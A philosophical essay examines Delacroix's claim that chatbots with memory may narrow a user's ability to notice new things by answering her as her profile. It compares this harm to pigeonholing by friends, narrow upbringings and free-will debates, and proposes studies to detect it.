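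Delacroix asks what we are trying to protect when we worry about manipulation. Many philosophers would say deliberation, which manipulators bypass or exploit. She thinks this can't explain why something still seems wrong when a manipulated person endorses who they have become, since that person may deliberate well.

Delacroix thinks these accounts overlook an ability that operates before we start reflecting. She calls it receptivity to emergent salience, and it lets a person notice something as important when nothing in her habits marks it as significant. Someone who has never cared about birds might stop on the way to work because she hears one singing, and find a year later that she has become a birdwatcher. No argument persuaded her that birds were interesting. Delacroix says this receptivity keeps our habits "plastic" and not merely "pliable", presumably meaning that they can develop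 in response to what we notice as well as bend when something pushes them.

People can keep this ability only if they sometimes encounter things that their past doesn't predict. Delacroix argues that a chatbot with its memory switched on threatens this ability because it answers a person "as her profile". Its answers fit the person she has been, and over time they narrow what she can notice as important.

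Dana's case shows how this might happen even with a well-meaning chatbot. Suppose it has noted that she is new to the city and lonely. She mentions a leaflet about a pottery class, and it tells her that a class would be a good way to meet people. When she asks about a choir, a walking route and a political meeting, it explains each time how this might help with her loneliness. Somebody who knew nothing about her might have told her that potters can make glazes from wood ash, which she might have found fascinating. Every answer was true and considerate, none of her beliefs need have changed, and she may be proud of how well she is dealing with her loneliness.

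Delacroix says this is still a harm. It damages a capacity, even if it frustrates none of the person's goals, and it "does not wait on a wrong". A harm leaves someone worse off, while a wrong breaches a duty that another person owed them. A fever that destroys someone's sense of smell harms them, though nobody has wronged them. If Delacroix is right, we can conclude that a chatbot has harmed its user without finding a manipulator, an injustice or an infringed right. Klenk, by contrast, explains manipulated behaviour by an injustice, and Gibert looks for some other right.

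She also concludes that hyperpersuasion may threaten us more by making each person conform to "her own record" than by making everybody alike. McKenna's marketplace could narrow a whole society's arguments in one direction, while Delacroix's chatbot could narrow a million people, each in a different direction.

### What a chatbot's memory contains

The memory she has in mind consists of notes on old conversations, which the software gives back to the model. Dobson (2026), in *Hypomnemata and the New Industrialization of Memory in GenAI*, dates the arrival of this kind of memory in the big commercial chatbots to early 2025.

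Users write very little of this record themselves. Zannettou (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them without being asked. About half contained psychological insights about the user. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, complains that such a log records what a system inferred people meant more than what they said. That may be too harsh, because 84% of the entries in Zannettou's sample came directly from what users had told the chatbot. But Delacroix's objection applies even to accurate entries, since a correct note that Dana is lonely could narrow the answers she gets for years.

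Delacroix's argument depends on chatbots using their notes in a way that narrows their answers. A chatbot could instead use a profile to work out what a person had never come across, and suggest that. Many people also use chatbots to explore subjects that nobody they know could discuss with them. Whether memory makes the answers narrower is a question of fact, and probably depends on the design. Delacroix doesn't seem to regard conversation with AI as bad in itself. Dartmouth's *The Architecture of Moral Attention* (2025) lists the role of conversation as a "moral experimentation window" among her research interests.

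### Habits, old friends and a narrow upbringing

People's attention can narrow without chatbots. A man who has read one newspaper and holidayed in one village for forty years may notice less and less that is new to him. Learning a skill also narrows attention, since a good chess player no longer considers most of the legal moves. If every narrowing were a harm, much of education would be harmful, so Delacroix needs to distinguish ordinary specialisation from damage. Her emphasis on a person's surroundings offers a way to do this, because the chess player still lives among people who don't care about chess and might draw her attention to something else.

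Old friends are a harder test, because they too respond to us as the people we used to be. A friend from school orders you a beer before you can say that you've stopped drinking, or laughs when you mention an opera because you were never the type. This can be oppressive, and people sometimes move away to escape it. We normally call it pigeonholing rather than manipulation, and "pigeonholing" describes Delacroix's worry fairly well.

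A friend's memory still differs from a chatbot's log. Gaertner observes that a friend "forgets, misremembers, and checks in", while a log does none of these things. A friend's forgetting can be useful because it gives us a chance to describe ourselves again. Friends also bring news from their own lives, such as a sick dog or a new hobby, that has nothing to do with our history, and different friends usually have different pictures of us. People who move to a new city leave their reputation behind, but people who switch chatbots may be able to take theirs along. In March 2026, Google launched a tool that imports people's memories from other AI services into its chatbot, Gemini. On the other hand, users can switch off a chatbot's memory before raising a subject, which they can't do with a friend's.

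A narrow upbringing does more damage than either. Parents in a closed community may choose a child's school, books, friends and future work, and she may grow up contented and grateful. Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future, which parents violate if they close off important options before the child is old enough to choose. His argument covers some of Delacroix's worry, including the possibility that the person will endorse the result. It doesn't cover an adult like Dana, who still has every option but has become less likely to notice some of them. Feinberg also describes a wrong, whereas Delacroix wants to identify a harm whether or not anyone did wrong.

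The village controls nearly everything a child sees, whereas a chatbot is one influence among many. If Dana talks to it for half an hour a day and spends the rest of her time among colleagues and strangers, the narrowing may be slight. It would be more serious if the same profile also influenced which news and products she saw, or if she had stopped seeing other people.

So Delacroix's argument only partly supports the claim that AI persuasion is a new kind of persuasion. She may well be right that accounts of manipulation miss this harm, but they also miss it in the cases of the friend and the village, so the concept was already incomplete for influence between people. Chatbots give us a reason to pay more attention to this old harm, which philosophers of manipulation had mostly left aside.

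### Reshaping a whole character

Philosophers of free will have thought for decades about people who endorse values that someone else instilled in them. In that debate, "manipulation" usually means replacing most of a person's values at once, by brainwashing or brain surgery, which is much more drastic than Irving's sulking.

In Alfred Mele's best-known example, Ann is a philosopher who works very hard because she values philosophy above nearly everything. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares about other things as well. Their dean wants more publications, so he has brainwashers give Beth values like Ann's while she sleeps. Beth wakes up, examines her new values and wholeheartedly approves of them. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous in living by these values and that Beth, at least at first, isn't. Since the two women now have similar minds, the difference must lie in how each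 got her values. Harry Frankfurt denied that history matters in this way. He held that if a manipulator gives someone a new character, she can still be responsible for what she then does, because all of us owe our characters to circumstances we didn't control.

Dana doesn't fit this debate well, because her chatbot keeps reflecting her own values back to her, whereas the brainwashers replaced Beth's with somebody else's. Frankfurt would find nothing wrong if Dana wholeheartedly accepts her values. Mele would ask whether anyone had bypassed her control over her own mind to install new values, and nobody has. Both approaches find little to object to, which gives Delacroix some support. But Mele also thinks it matters whether a person could still shed a value. If Dana never meets anything that might make her reconsider, her values may become hard to shed without anyone having installed them.

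Derk Pereboom's argument bears more directly on upbringing. He describes four cases in which a man called Plum commits a murder for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists control his reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, his family and community trained him rigorously to be selfish when he was too young to prevent it. In the last, Plum is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between one case and the next, and concludes that Plum isn't responsible in any of them.

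If Pereboom is right, a character shaped by a chatbot's memory is no less free than one shaped by parents, because neither is free in the sense that responsibility requires. Many of his opponents would say that we are responsible despite our upbringing as long as we can later examine and revise what it gave us. That reply depends on people being able to revise their values, which they can hardly do if nothing ever strikes them as a reason to. Delacroix's receptivity would then matter to both sides. But her question is different from theirs, since Dana could be fully responsible for how she spends her Saturdays and still have lost something valuable.

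### How anyone could tell

Existing research isn't designed to find this kind of harm. A persuasion experiment measures how far an opinion moves, and Dana's opinions don't move. Clinical reports cover more dramatic changes. *Playing with the dials of belief* describes delusions that clinicians have associated with long chatbot conversations, as well as milder shifts in conviction and "revelatory" experiences that users report. Narrowing produces no event to report. Asking people directly wouldn't work either, because they can't list what they failed to notice.

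Researchers could randomly assign new users to a chatbot with or without memory for a year, because people who already like routine may be more willing to leave memory on if given the choice. Every few months, the researchers could ask what users had taken up, read about or wondered about outside the chatbot, and test how well each person's early conversations predicted the answers. If Delacroix is right, the lives of users with memory should become more predictable from their past than the lives of users without it. Both groups would need early records of the same length, because longer records make anyone easier to predict.

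The same data could separate her worry from the more familiar fear that AI makes everyone think alike. If AI made people more alike, the differences between their interests would shrink. If it tied people to their records, each person's range of interests would narrow, but people's interests could stay as different from one another's as before.

A second test could measure noticing more directly. The researchers could send everyone on the same walk through an unfamiliar part of town and ask them afterwards what they had noticed. Independent judges who had read each person's early conversations could then rate how surprising the answers were. The test would be crude, and a lively street might hide any effect of a year's conversations.

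Even a clear result would not show whether people had lost the ability to notice new things or only the opportunity. To find out, the researchers could switch off the chatbot's memory and repeat the walk a few months later. If people's answers became surprising again, the chatbot had limited their opportunities that year without damaging the capacity that Delacroix wants to protect.
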